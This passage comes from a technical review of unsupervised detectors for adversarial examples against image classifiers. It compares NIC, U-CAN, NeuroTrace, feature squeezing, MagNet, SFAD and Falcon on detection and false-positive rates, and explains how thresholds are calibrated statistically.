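| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 3.8% | 8% | 92% (JSMA) |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 14.6% | 28% | 92% (DeepFool) |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 9.9% | 19% | 89% (DeepFool) |
| ImageNet, Inceptionv3 | 13.8% | 21% | 90% (DeepFool) |
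| ImageNet, MobileNets | 7.2% | 18% | 100% |

NIC caught every FGSM example, including those on CIFAR-10, where feature squeezing caught about a fifth. Its running time is also modest, because it reuses activations that the classifier computes anyway. Even the 28% overhead on ResNet50 is far less than the time a second full pass through the network would take.

NIC's weak point is its false-positive rate (FPR) on ImageNet. With ResNet50, it flagged 14.6% of clean photographs. Ma and colleagues used NIC's default settings and did not aim for a fixed FPR, so these detection rates are not comparable with ones measured at 5%. Lowering ResNet50's FPR to 5% would mean accepting more inputs of every kind, including some of the attacks NIC detected.

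The true rate could be even higher if Ma and colleagues left out clean images that the classifier gets wrong, as their definition of a benign input suggests.

Ma and colleagues' figures for ImageNet also conflict. For VGG19, the FPR is 9.9% in the table of pixel attacks, 15.2% in a table of attacks that add dirt, patches or lighting changes, and 2.5% in a comparison with other detectors. For Inceptionv3, it is 13.8% in one place and 7.2% in another. The detection rates listed with the 7.2% match Inceptionv3's, but the FPR is the one reported for MobileNets. NIC picks some of its settings at random to hinder informed attackers, and the clean samples may have differed, but Ma and colleagues don't explain a gap this large. Their 14.6% for ResNet50 is better read as "somewhere above 10%" than as a precise rate.

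The comparison with other detectors also shows what each kind of invariant contributes. The CW column gives results for the L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, with the next class as the target.

| Checks used | FPR | FGSM | DeepFool | CW, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, provenance only | 2.6% | 52% | 69% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, values only | 1.2% | 100% | 78% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, both | 3.8% | 100% | 91% | 98% |
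| ImageNet, provenance only | 5.8% | 30% | 81% | 100% |
| ImageNet, values only | 1.4% | 99% | 53% | 29% |
| ImageNet, both | 7.2% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Value checks and provenance checks are both needed because they catch different attacks. FGSM changes nearly every pixel a little, which shifts activations throughout the first layers, so the value checks detect it. The L0 version of CW changes few pixels and leaves most activations at ordinary values, but the few that change activate different neurons in later layers, which the provenance checks detect.

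### A Few Large Shifts: recovering earlier layers from the last

NIC compares neighbouring layers through their predictions. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, compare activations directly, starting from a measurement of how an attack spreads through a network. They ran a clean image and an altered copy through the same classifier and measured d(k), the mean squared difference between their activations at layer k. The growth from one layer to the next is

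growth(k) = d(k + 1) / d(k)

The method uses harmless alterations to set an upper limit for each step. Across 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, random crops, mirroring and random noise exceeded at least one limit 3.6% of the time, while attacks did so 87.5% of the time. On average, the single largest step accounted for 70% of an attack's total growth.

A detector in use has no clean original to compare with. Yun and colleagues therefore train small networks on clean images to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer. If an attack makes the representation jump halfway through the classifier, the layers before and after the jump no longer fit together, and the reconstruction of some layer should go wrong. Their first score, recovery testing, is

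RT(x) = (log n − H) × log(mean error)

Here n is the number of reconstructed layers. H is the entropy of their errors after a softmax turns the errors into shares. The first factor is zero when all layers have the same error and grows as the error concentrates in one. With four layers and invented errors:

| Errors | Mean error | log n − H | RT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
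| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 2 | 1.12 | 0.78 |

The formula doesn't detect an error spread evenly over the layers, however large it is. It also works only when the mean error is above 1, because below 1 the logarithm is negative and a concentrated error lowers the score.

Nothing comes after the classifier's output from which to reconstruct it, so a second score, logit-layer testing (LT), covers that end of the network. It applies up to six learned transformations to the image and measures

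LT(x) = average of [log(uncertainty × change in output) − log(change in features)]

The uncertainty is the entropy of the classifier's probabilities for the original image. Training adjusts the transformations to minimize LT on clean images, so that they change the inner layers a lot and the prediction very little. The prediction should change more on an attacked image. However, a confident prediction has an entropy near zero, so the uncertainty factor lowers LT when an attack produces a confident wrong label.

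To combine the scores, Yun and colleagues rank each one among the scores of clean images, convert the rank to a position on a standard normal curve, and add the squares:

RLT(x) = RT_norm(x)² + LT_norm(x)²

A clean image at the median of both scores gets 0. One that is two standard deviations from the median on RT and at the median on LT gets 4. If the two scores were independent, a threshold of about 6 would give a 5% FPR. Because the deviations are squared, an unusually low score counts as much as an unusually high one.

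The method fits the reconstruction networks, the ranking and the threshold on separate sets of clean images, without any attack data. Tests of different sizes for the reconstruction networks did use attacks, but the average AUC varied by at most about two percentage points, so choosing a size that way would gain little. The table gives AUCs against static attackers. The Square attack changes random square regions and needs only the classifier's outputs.

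| Dataset and attack | RT | LT | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.9993 | 0.9750 | 0.9985 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 0.9999 | 0.9960 | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10, Square | 0.8538 | 0.9747 | 0.9595 |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 0.9431 | 0.9618 | 0.9760 |
| ImageNet, PGD | 0.9999 | 0.9789 | 0.9999 |
| ImageNet, CW | 0.9218 | 0.9406 | 0.9119 |

With an AUC of 0.9999, the detector must catch at least 99.7% of those attacks at a 5% FPR. An AUC below 0.95, as for CW on ImageNet, doesn't guarantee that it will catch any attacks at that FPR. The combined score also did worse on CW on ImageNet than either of its parts, possibly because the squares give high scores to clean images with unusually low RT or LT, which can then rank as high as the attacks.

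One test does report results at a fixed FPR. It used SimBA, an attack that only queries the classifier's outputs. Without the detector, the CIFAR-10 classifier was still right on 5.5% of the images it had labelled correctly before the attack. With the detector set to a 5% FPR, 2.4% of the attacks both fooled the classifier and evaded detection. If both figures describe the same attacked images, the detector caught about 97.5% of the successful attacks. Attackers who knew about the detector did far better against it.

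The detector's extra networks have about 1.5 times as many parameters as the CIFAR-10 classifier. BEYOND's second model has about 12 times as many.

### U-CAN: tightening the clusters first

Activations from an ordinary classifier form loose, overlapping clusters, especially in early layers, so a small shift is hard to notice. U-CAN, Mizrahi and colleagues' detector, first rearranges the activations using a small auxiliary network at each chosen layer. This network compresses them into a short vector and scales it to length 1, so every image becomes a point on a sphere. Each class has a centre on the same sphere.

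The auxiliary networks train on labelled clean images with ArcFace, a method from face recognition. ArcFace adds a fixed margin to the angle between an image and its own class centre, so training treats the image as further away than it is. Suppose a cat picture is 30° from the cat centre and 45° from the dog centre. Ordinary training would already give it a fairly low loss. With an added margin of 20°, the picture is treated as 50° from the cat centre, further than it is from the dog centre, so training keeps pulling it closer to the cat centre. This makes the clusters tighter and further apart, so an adversarial example that moves from one towards another should be easier to detect.

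U-CAN then needs an existing detector to evaluate the points. One option is deep k-nearest neighbours (DKNN), which looks up the most similar stored clean images at several layers and flags inputs that fit them poorly. The other is deep neural rejection (DNR), which puts SVMs on several layers and combines their outputs.

Mizrahi and colleagues trained these networks without attacks and chose the layers by how well clean classes separate, but they used attack data to set the threshold. For every combination of detector, attack, model and dataset, they chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate. A defender who doesn't know the attack could not do this, so the published results are best cases, and the detector as tested is not fully unsupervised.

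They report F1 scores and not detection rates at a fixed FPR. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images,

F1 = 2T / (1 + T + F)

where T is the detection rate and F the FPR. Flagging everything gives T = F = 1 and an F1 of 66.7%, which is close to what DNR scored in many of the tests without U-CAN. Any other F1 score fits a range of results. These are for U-CAN with DNR at a budget of 8/255:

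| Test | F1 | Detection rate if FPR were 0 | FPR if detection rate were 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ImageNet subset, vision transformer | 98.9% | 97.8% | 2.2% |
| AutoAttack, CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 62.6% | 59.7% |

The first result is good anywhere in its range, but the second could come from a detector that flags more than half of all clean images.

Adding U-CAN to existing detectors helped on average. At the same budget, it raised mean F1 against AutoAttack from 78.7% to 83.6% for DKNN and from 77.9% to 85.8% for DNR. But on ResNet-50 and the ImageNet subset, which had only six classes, it lowered DNR's score against AutoAttack from 99.4% to 92.6%.

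### NeuroTrace: the whole path as a graph

NIC's derived models reduce each layer to a list of class probabilities. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) keeps much more information by recording a graph of each input's path through the network. The nodes are neurons or channels (groups of neurons) whose activation exceeds a cutoff, and the edges carry the network's weights between them. For a small CIFAR-10 classifier, one image produces about 2,300 nodes and 109,000 edges. A second neural network, designed to take graphs as input, then classifies the path as adversarial or normal.

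NeuroTrace examines the same provenance as NIC, but it is a supervised detector. Its graph network trains on labelled clean and adversarial graphs, 800 of each per attack in the main CIFAR-10 test. At a 1% FPR, it caught 89% to 99% of examples of the attack it had trained on. That rate is uncertain, because 1% of the 200 clean test images is only two false alarms. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the usual 8/255. Changes that large are easier to detect and often easy to see.

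Ben Hmida and colleagues also trained on attacks that use the classifier's gradients and tested on attacks that don't, and the reverse. The detection rate at a 1% FPR was between 93% and 100%. The percentages are multiples of one-thirtieth, so there were probably about 30 clean images per test, too few to measure an FPR of 1%.

The method is currently too slow for many uses. The paper gives 15 to 25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image in one place, but its measurements of the full extraction show 16 to 21 seconds, and it recommends the method for offline audits. CIGA, a 2024 method that Ben Hmida and colleagues use as their baseline, is more similar to the unsupervised detectors. It keeps only the nodes that matter most to a prediction and fits one-class classifiers to the graphs of clean inputs. In their comparison, it detected 90% to 99% of attacks, but they don't state the corresponding FPR.

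### Why clean inputs break invariants

The large number of activations in a layer is one cause of false positives. In a layer with 10,000 independent activations, each with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance of a clean image from the average would be about 10,000, with a standard deviation of 141. An attack that moved 20 activations by two standard deviations each would add only about 80, well within the normal spread. A threshold low enough to catch half of these attacks would also flag about 29% of clean images. Real activations are not independent, and one-class SVMs are more sophisticated than a simple distance threshold, but the same difficulty may explain why NIC's value checks caught only 29% of the L0 version of CW on ImageNet at an FPR of 1.4%.

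Compressing the activations helps but can add errors. In NIC's comparison tables, the value checks flagged 1.2% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and 1.4% on ImageNet, while the provenance checks flagged 2.6% and 5.8%. ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of them similar breeds of dog, so an early layer's derived model will often misclassify an ordinary photograph. The next layer then corrects the error, and the correction can look like the effect of an attack. The ImageNet figures are doubtful, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

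False positives from separate checks add up here too. In all nine of NIC's comparisons, the full detector's FPR equals the sum of the provenance and value FPRs to the last decimal, so the two kinds of check evidently flagged almost entirely different clean images.

Unusual but clean inputs may also cause false positives, because a one-class classifier learns only what its training images looked like. It cannot distinguish an attack from a clean photograph taken in bad weather. NIC caught all the test images that attackers had brightened, darkened or speckled with black dots to imitate a dirty lens. Ma and colleagues present this as a success, and those images had fooled the image classifier. But the value checks respond to changed activations whether or not the label is wrong, so they could also flag a dim photograph that the image classifier labels correctly.

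Yun and colleagues found that after severe shifts in the kind of image, the old threshold could flag too many clean images. Setting a new threshold on clean images from the new source brought the FPR back to between 4.5% and 5.4% in all five cases. This works when the camera or location changes and the operator can collect clean images from the new one, but not for a single odd photograph among ordinary ones.

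## What side-by-side tests found

The papers that introduced these detectors each used their own classifiers, attacks and false-positive rates, so nobody can rank the detectors from those results. Two studies each compared eight detectors, using the same classifiers and attacks for every detector. One is a 2021 review by Aldahdooh and colleagues, revised in 2022. The other is by Shen and colleagues and includes their own detector, Falcon. All the results below are for static attackers. Only feature squeezing and MagNet appear in both studies, and each did better in one of them.

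### Five unsupervised detectors in one review

Aldahdooh and colleagues trained one classifier per dataset. The classifiers correctly labeled 98.7% of clean images from MNIST, 89.1% from CIFAR-10, 95.0% from SVHN and 65% from Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes. All the attacks were untargeted, and the detection rates include only successful ones. Five of the eight detectors were unsupervised: feature squeezing, MagNet, NIC, DNR and SFAD.

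DNR, from *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019), trains an SVM on each of the classifier's last three layers, and a fourth SVM to combine their class scores. It flags an input if the fourth SVM's highest score is below a threshold.

*Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) presents SFAD, which replaces the SVMs with four small neural networks that can abstain from labeling an input. SFAD flags an input if these networks have low confidence or abstain, or if the fourth network's label differs from the deployed classifier's.

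The table gives the average detection rate against white-box attacks, followed by the false-positive rate (FPR). Each average covers 17 to 19 combinations of attack and budget.

| Detector | Intended FPR | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 5% | 94.61% at 5.27% | 43.90% at 5.07% | 35.07% at 5.10% | 28.55% at 5.33% |
| MagNet | 1% on MNIST, otherwise 5% | 78.69% at 0.20% | 10.11% at 0.77% | 40.40% at 0.49% | 1.19% at 0.90% |
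| DNR | 10% | 67.20% at 10.01% | 27.15% at 10.01% | 34.46% at 10.00% | not tested |
| SFAD | 10% | 90.02% at 10.79% | 51.69% at 10.90% | 49.76% at 11.02% | 35.46% at 16.38% |
| NIC | about 10% | 99.84% at 10.12% | 78.65% at 10.08% | 85.67% at 9.99% | 100% at 10.09% |

NIC had the highest average on every dataset, and none of the review's four authors had worked on it. Three of them had designed SFAD. In the review's own MNIST results, NIC and feature squeezing both caught more attacks than SFAD and flagged fewer clean images, although the authors write that SFAD did best overall on that dataset.

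NIC's score on Tiny ImageNet is hard to believe. NIC caught 100% of examples in all 17 white-box tests and in four black-box tests, although the other detectors caught far fewer examples of some of these attacks than of others. If the clean and attacked images were processed slightly differently, NIC could have been detecting that difference.

The review's three supervised detectors did not clearly beat the unsupervised ones. The best supervised detector on CIFAR-10, LID, measures how an input's distances to its nearest neighbours grow. It was trained on each attack it was tested on, and detected 67% of attacks at an average FPR of 10%. NIC, an unsupervised detector, detected 79% at about the same FPR without training on any attacks.

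### False-positive rates that missed their targets

MagNet's FPR on CIFAR-10 was 0.77%, less than a sixth of the intended 5%. A misplaced decimal point may explain the gap. MagNet's original settings allowed each reconstruction-error detector to flag 0.1% of clean images on MNIST and 0.5% on CIFAR-10, exactly a tenth of the review's stated targets. If the review used these settings for its two detectors, their combined FPR would be at most 0.2% on MNIST and 1% on the other datasets, and all four measured rates are within these limits. If so, MagNet ran with a much higher threshold than intended and missed attacks it would otherwise have caught.

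The review also tested only part of MagNet. Aldahdooh and colleagues left out the reformer, which repairs images, and note that this makes their results lower than MagNet's original results. They used only reconstruction error and left out the detectors that compare the classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction.

By contrast, SFAD exceeded its target, flagging 16.38% of clean images on Tiny ImageNet instead of 10%. The likely cause is its rule of flagging every image that SFAD and the classifier label differently. This rule has no threshold to adjust, and the labels will differ more often when there are 200 classes and the classifier is right only 65% of the time.

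DNR's false-positive rate was within 0.01 percentage points of its target in every test, probably because the team set its threshold on clean test images. NIC has no target in the review, but its final one-class SVM used a setting that lets about 10% of training images fall outside the boundary.

Because of these differences, some comparisons in the table can't be settled. A defender can halve a detector's FPR by ignoring half of its flags at random, which also halves the detection rate. On CIFAR-10, this would leave NIC with a detection rate of 39.3% at an FPR of 5.04%, slightly worse than feature squeezing. Raising NIC's threshold would almost certainly work better than ignoring flags at random, but the published numbers aren't enough to establish that NIC would still be ahead at an FPR of 5%. On SVHN, NIC would still be ahead, because it would catch 42.8% of attacks even with half its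 flags ignored, compared with 35.1% for feature squeezing.

SFAD's lead over feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 is much less certain. Ignoring half of SFAD's flags would reduce its detection rate to 25.8% and its false-positive rate to 5.45%.

Other comparisons need no adjustment. Feature squeezing beat DNR on all three datasets where both ran, at about half the FPR. MagNet beat DNR on MNIST and SVHN. On SVHN it also beat feature squeezing, while flagging about a tenth as many clean images. But MagNet caught almost nothing on Tiny ImageNet. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute this to the fact that attacks on colour photographs need only small changes, which barely raise the reconstruction error.

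### Attacks that look cleaner than clean images

Feature squeezing flagged 5.07% of clean CIFAR-10 images but only 0.2% of PGD examples with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. Flagging 5.07% of inputs at random would have caught about 25 times as many of these attacks. The wrong predictions are probably too stable for squeezing to change, as with the strong CW examples on ImageNet.

The trend is visible across PGD attacks of different strengths on CIFAR-10. The L1 budget limits the sum of all changes.

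| PGD budget | Feature squeezing (FPR 5.07%) | SFAD (FPR 10.90%) | NIC (FPR 10.08%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, 5 | 75.6% | 66.1% | 56.1% |
| L1, 10 | 70.7% | 30.3% | 74.6% |
| L1, 15 | 56.6% | 13.7% | 92.3% |
| L2, 0.25 | 73.6% | 35.0% | 72.2% |
| L2, 0.5 | 45.4% | 11.0% | 97.2% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 8.2% | 29.5% | 100% |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 0.2% | 52.9% | 100% |

As the budget grows, feature squeezing gets worse and NIC gets better. A stronger attack makes the wrong prediction more stable, but it also disturbs the inner layers more. At half NIC's FPR, feature squeezing caught more attacks than NIC both at the weakest L1 budget and against JSMA, where it caught 78.2% and NIC caught 51.6%. NIC's higher average therefore partly reflects how many strong PGD and BIM settings the review included.

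The review's grey-box tests support this explanation. In these tests, the attacker builds the examples on a substitute classifier, so the real classifier should misclassify them less firmly. Feature squeezing's detection rate against PGD with a budget of 8/255 rose from 8.2% to 46.4%. SFAD also did better on average, at 65.5% on CIFAR-10. The team did not include NIC because it was too slow to train.

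SFAD had similar trouble with strong attacks on Tiny ImageNet. It flagged 16.38% of clean images but only 5.9% of PGD examples with a budget of 16/255. Its own paper reports an average detection rate of at least 65% against PGD. In the review, its detection rate averages 33% across the eight PGD settings on CIFAR-10, although the two papers may average over different tests.

MagNet's detection rate on CIFAR-10 was below its false-positive rate of 0.77% in 14 of 18 tests. Its average detection rate was 10.11%, but this falls to 4.8% without one test, FGSM with a budget of 32/255, in which it detected every example. At half that budget, it missed 97% of FGSM examples.

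The ranking changed again when the detectors were tested on four black-box attacks. Two of the attacks searched for a wrong label by querying the classifier repeatedly, one changed individual pixels, and one rotated and shifted the image. On average, SFAD caught 93% of these on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN, while NIC caught 58% and 80%. An operator who mainly expects attackers without access to the classifier's weights might reasonably prefer SFAD.

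### Falcon against seven other detectors

Shen and colleagues ran ten untargeted attacks on a ResNet50 classifier for each of four datasets. Besides CIFAR-10 and the full ImageNet, they used a ten-class subset of ImageNet and photographs of 100 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They compared Falcon with feature squeezing, MagNet, BEYOND and four detectors that have not come up yet:

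- A2D attacks the input again and measures how hard it is to change the label.
- CNet generates an image from the predicted label and compares it with the input.
- MIAED trains a second classifier and flags any input on which the two labels differ.
- RS adds Gaussian noise to copies of the input and flags it if the label changes. It adapts randomised smoothing, which was designed to make classifiers robust and not to detect attacks.

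Each range below runs from the detector's worst attack to its best.

| Detector | FPR | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 10 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 5% | 85–94% | 94–99% | 89–94% | 89–98% |
| BEYOND | 5% | 74–90% | 85–91% | 68–81% | 64–73% |
| CNet | 5% | 71–90% | 69–96% | 67–86% | 64–88% |
| A2D | 5% | 69–78% | 67–76% | 60–72% | 60–68% |
| MIAED | 8–11% | 69–82% | 70–81% | 66–73% | 63–79% |
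| RS | 10–24% | 67–82% | 71–79% | 52–64% | 60–70% |
| MagNet | 5% | 2–84% | 33–82% | 30–66% | 50–69% |
| Feature squeezing | 5% | 5–46% | 24–86% | 17–65% | 40–52% |

Falcon won all 40 tests. Shen and colleagues designed Falcon and ran the other detectors with default parameters, which may not suit these classifiers.

RS and MIAED have higher FPRs because they only check whether two labels differ. RS flagged 24% of clean CelebA photographs, and the defender has no threshold to raise to lower that rate. But RS queries the classifier about 1,000 times per image, so a defender could count how many noisy copies change label and set a threshold on that count. RS's rates on CelebA are all whole percentages, which suggests a test on about 100 images, so the 24% is a rough estimate.

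BEYOND's developers reported catching 93.4% of AutoAttack examples on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 5%, but when Shen and colleagues repeated the test, they measured 74.4%. Against PGD, they measured 89.5%, higher than the developers' 82.8%. Falcon's lead over BEYOND on CIFAR-10 was 2 to 11 percentage points, less than the 19-point difference between the two AutoAttack results. On the full ImageNet, the lead was 11 to 25 points, which is harder to explain by test settings.

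MagNet did far better here than in the review, catching 84% of CW examples on CIFAR-10 rather than 13%. The attacks and classifiers differed, and in this test MagNet had an actual FPR of 5% and also compared the classifier's predictions. It beat feature squeezing on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 attacks, although feature squeezing had the higher CIFAR-10 average in the review.

The FPRs of exactly 5.00% suggest that the team set the thresholds on the clean test images. This makes the comparison fairer, but it hides how much each FPR would change on new images, as SFAD's did in the review.

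Falcon also needs suitable clean images to train on. Against AutoAttack at an FPR of 5%, a version trained on CIFAR-10 caught 85% of attacks on CIFAR-10, 59% on the full ImageNet and 6% on CelebA, barely better than the 5% that random flagging would catch. A version trained on CelebA caught 91% on CelebA but at most 16% on the other datasets.

### Tests on six commercial services

A third party that runs a detector may not know every label a service can return. Shen and colleagues first simulated this by training Falcon on the ten-class subset and testing it on the full ImageNet. Falcon still caught 81% to 85% of attacks on ResNet50, while feature squeezing caught 18% to 27% and MagNet 31% to 35%. CNet and MIAED could not handle labels missing from their training data, so the team left them out.

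The drop in feature squeezing's detection rate, from 65% to 24% against CW, is odd. The method learns only its threshold from images, so at the same FPR it should have done about as well as before. The classifier was apparently the same, because RS's rates for seven of the ten attacks match the earlier ones to the second decimal. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to patterns that feature squeezing learned from the training labels, but the method doesn't learn from labels.

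They then tested image-recognition services from Baidu, Tencent, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Google, using 100 ImageNet photographs from outside the usual 1,000 classes and four attacks that do not need the classifier's weights. The ranges cover the six services.

| Detector | FPR | VNIFGSM | HopSkipJump | Hybrid | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 5% | 85–96% | 86–96% | 79–95% | 78–94% |
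| RS | 11–15% | 66–73% | 71–76% | 64–71% | 59–68% |
| MagNet | 5% | 28–33% | 56–60% | 24–31% | 7–17% |
| Feature squeezing | 5% | 22–29% | 44–48% | 18–26% | 6–13% |

An FPR of 5% on 100 clean images means five false alarms, and the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. But Falcon's lead over the other detectors is too large to be due to chance. RS, the next-best detector, was also impractically slow, taking about 700 seconds per image on Baidu's service, compared with 1.6 seconds for Falcon.

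### Three results for feature squeezing against CW

Feature squeezing detected at least 98% of Carlini-Wagner adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 in the original paper, 56% in the review and 5.6% in the Falcon paper. The false-positive rate was about 5% in all three tests.

| | Xu and colleagues | Aldahdooh and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 98–100% | 56.2% | 5.55% |
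| Squeezers | 5-bit colour, 2×2 median, non-local means (13-3-2) | the same three | default settings |
| Attack | targeted, all three norms | untargeted, L-infinity | untargeted, L2 |
| Confidence | tuned high, about 98% on average | setting of 0 | setting of 1 |
| Classifier | DenseNet, 94.8% accurate | eight-layer network, 89.1% accurate | ResNet50, 94.75% accurate |

The attack's confidence setting probably explains much of the difference. This setting is the minimum lead the wrong class must have over every other class in the classifier's raw outputs. At 0, CW can stop as soon as the wrong class is barely ahead. If all but the top two classes have negligible probability, those two then have about 0.5 each. As with DeepFool's barely misclassified examples, the score then cannot exceed about 1.0, which is below the original CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.1402.

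At that threshold, feature squeezing would miss nearly all such examples. The review's detector caught 56%, so its threshold was probably lower, or the attack often went further than necessary. Aldahdooh and colleagues also ran a high-confidence version of CW. Feature squeezing caught 68% of those examples at a budget of 8/255 and 44% at 16/255, which suggests it works best on examples that are neither barely misclassified nor very stable.

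With a setting of 1, softmax gives the two classes probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, so the highest possible score is 2 × (1 − 0.27) = 1.46. Feature squeezing could still catch these examples at the original threshold, but not at any threshold above 1.46.

A threshold that high is plausible for the ResNet50 classifier. If squeezing moves more than 5% of clean images from near-certainty in one class to near-certainty in another, the threshold has to be close to the maximum of 2. In an earlier test on a different CIFAR-10 classifier, the 2×2 median filter changed the label of 18% of clean images. A high threshold would also fit the fact that feature squeezing caught 46% of PGD examples on the same ResNet50, since PGD usually produces more confident wrong labels.

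The classifier's accuracy also matters. Xu and colleagues correctly sorted only 87.5% of clean images and CW examples with the less accurate classifier in their 2017 note. But accuracy can't explain the result for ResNet50, which was about as accurate as the original DenseNet.

The squeezers cannot explain the review's lower rate, because the review used the same ones as the original test. The choice of squeezers may have contributed to the 5.6%, however. Shen and colleagues describe feature squeezing as using methods such as JPEG compression, which Xu and colleagues suggested for future work but did not use. One unsuitable squeezer can ruin the whole detector, because the joint threshold has to be at least as high as that squeezer's own. For example, adding one-bit colour to the original CIFAR-10 squeezers would raise the joint threshold almost to its maximum of 2.

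## How the false-positive rate is set and what it means when attacks are rare

An unsupervised detector's threshold is a quantile of its scores on a calibration set of clean inputs. For a target false-positive rate (FPR) of 5%, the threshold is the 95% quantile, which only 5% of those scores exceed.

Yun and colleagues give an exact rule. Sort the n calibration scores from lowest to highest and use the score in position

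k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the target FPR. With 450 clean images and a target of 5%, k is 429, so 21 scores lie above the threshold. The 450 sorted scores leave 451 gaps, counting both ends, and a new clean image is equally likely to land in any of them. Since 22 of the gaps lie above the threshold, the expected FPR is 22/451, or 4.9%.

Xu and colleagues used a slightly looser rule for feature squeezing, under which at most 5% of the calibration scores may exceed the threshold. With 450 images, 22 scores may exceed it and the expected FPR is 5.1%, so the looser rule makes little difference. With 20 images, one score may exceed it, and the expected FPR could reach 2/21, or 9.5%. Yun and colleagues' rule would set the threshold at the highest of the 20 scores, for an expected FPR of 4.8%. With fewer than 19 images, no score is high enough to serve as the threshold under their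 rule.

### Does sampling error explain the 8.33% on ImageNet?

Even with a correct rule, a measured FPR will usually miss its target, because the test images are only a sample. If the true FPR is 5% and the tester has 450 clean images, the standard error is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 450) ≈ 0.010

or about one percentage point. About 95% of such tests would measure an FPR between 3% and 7%.

Feature squeezing flagged about 37 of 444 clean ImageNet images, a false-positive rate of 8.33%. If the threshold's true false-positive rate were 5%, a result that high would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

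But the threshold also came from a sample of about 450 images. If that sample included too few high scores, the threshold was too low, and the detector would flag too many clean images. For thresholds set this way, the true FPR lies between about 3.5% and 6.9% nine times in ten. Allowing for both samples, a random split of the 900 clean images would give a measured FPR of 8.33% or more about 3% of the time. Xu and colleagues tested three datasets, so the chance of at least one such result was about 9%.

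Sampling error alone could therefore explain the result, though it would take slightly bad luck. The true FPR at that threshold was still probably above 5%, and the best estimate from both halves of the data is about 6.7%.

### Conformal p-values and what they guarantee

The same calibration can give each input a p-value, as in PixelDefend's rank test, which uses what statisticians call a conformal p-value. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) define it in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. If unusual inputs get higher scores, the p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration scores and k is how many of them are at least as high as the input's score.

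For a clean input, the p-value falls at or below any given level t with probability at most t. This holds for any score, whatever its distribution, as long as the calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but the condition may fail if the calibration photographs come from last year's camera and the new photograph comes from this year's.

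The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy it and catch 5% of attacks. Magesh and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee a detection rate without knowing something about the abnormal inputs.

It is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that if the calibration scores happen to be low, the p-values of all later inputs tend to be too small. An operator with an unlucky calibration set might therefore have an FPR near 7% every day, rather than 7% one day and 3% the next.

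Magesh and colleagues consider the average guarantee too weak and prove one that applies to the calibration set actually used, which requires a stricter threshold. With 450 calibration images, an operator who wants 95% confidence that the true FPR is at most 5% can let only 14 scores exceed the threshold instead of 21. The expected FPR is then 3.3%, and the detector misses more attacks.

### What a stricter threshold costs

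Xu and colleagues measured this drawback when they compared feature squeezing with MagNet. They configured MagNet's detectors as its paper describes, then raised the feature-squeezing thresholds until both methods had the same false-positive rate. The detection rates are for successful attacks by static attackers.

| Dataset | Detector | FPR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Feature squeezing, original threshold | 3.98% | 98.15% |
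| MNIST | Feature squeezing, stricter threshold | 0.40% | 78.75% |
| MNIST | MagNet | 0.40% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feature squeezing, original threshold | 4.93% | 84.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feature squeezing, stricter threshold | 1.28% | 61.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 1.28% | 50.46% |

On MNIST, cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth raised the share of attacks that feature squeezing missed from about 1.9% to about 20%. On CIFAR-10, cutting it to about a quarter raised the share of missed attacks from 15% to 38%. A detection rate measured at a 5% false-positive rate therefore does not reliably predict the detection rate at 1%. Which of the two detectors ranks higher also depends on the dataset.

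The FPRs in this comparison are imprecise. They are consistent with 2 flags among about 502 clean digits and 7 among about 548 clean photographs. With 2 flags in 502, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 1.4%, so the two detectors' true FPRs on MNIST might differ several-fold even though their measured FPRs match.

### When one input faces several tests

Most of these detectors run more than one check. If three independent checks each flag 5% of clean inputs, a clean input passes all three with probability 0.95³, or 85.7%, so the detector flags 14.3% of them. The total would be 5% if the checks always flagged the same clean inputs, and 15% if they never overlapped. NIC's two kinds of check came close to having no overlap.

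Several methods combine p-values while keeping the overall FPR at its target. The table compares five of them on two invented inputs. Input A is mildly unusual on all three tests, with p-values of 0.030, 0.040 and 0.045. Input B is very unusual on one test and ordinary on the others, with p-values of 0.010, 0.600 and 0.800.

| Method | Combined p-value, A | Combined p-value, B | What it assumes about the tests |
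|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.090 | 0.030 | nothing |
| Simes | 0.045 | 0.030 | independent, or positively related in a certain way |
| Fisher | 0.003 | 0.099 | independent |
| Harmonic mean | 0.037 | 0.029 | approximate, but tolerates dependence |
| Twice the average | 0.077 | 0.940 | nothing |

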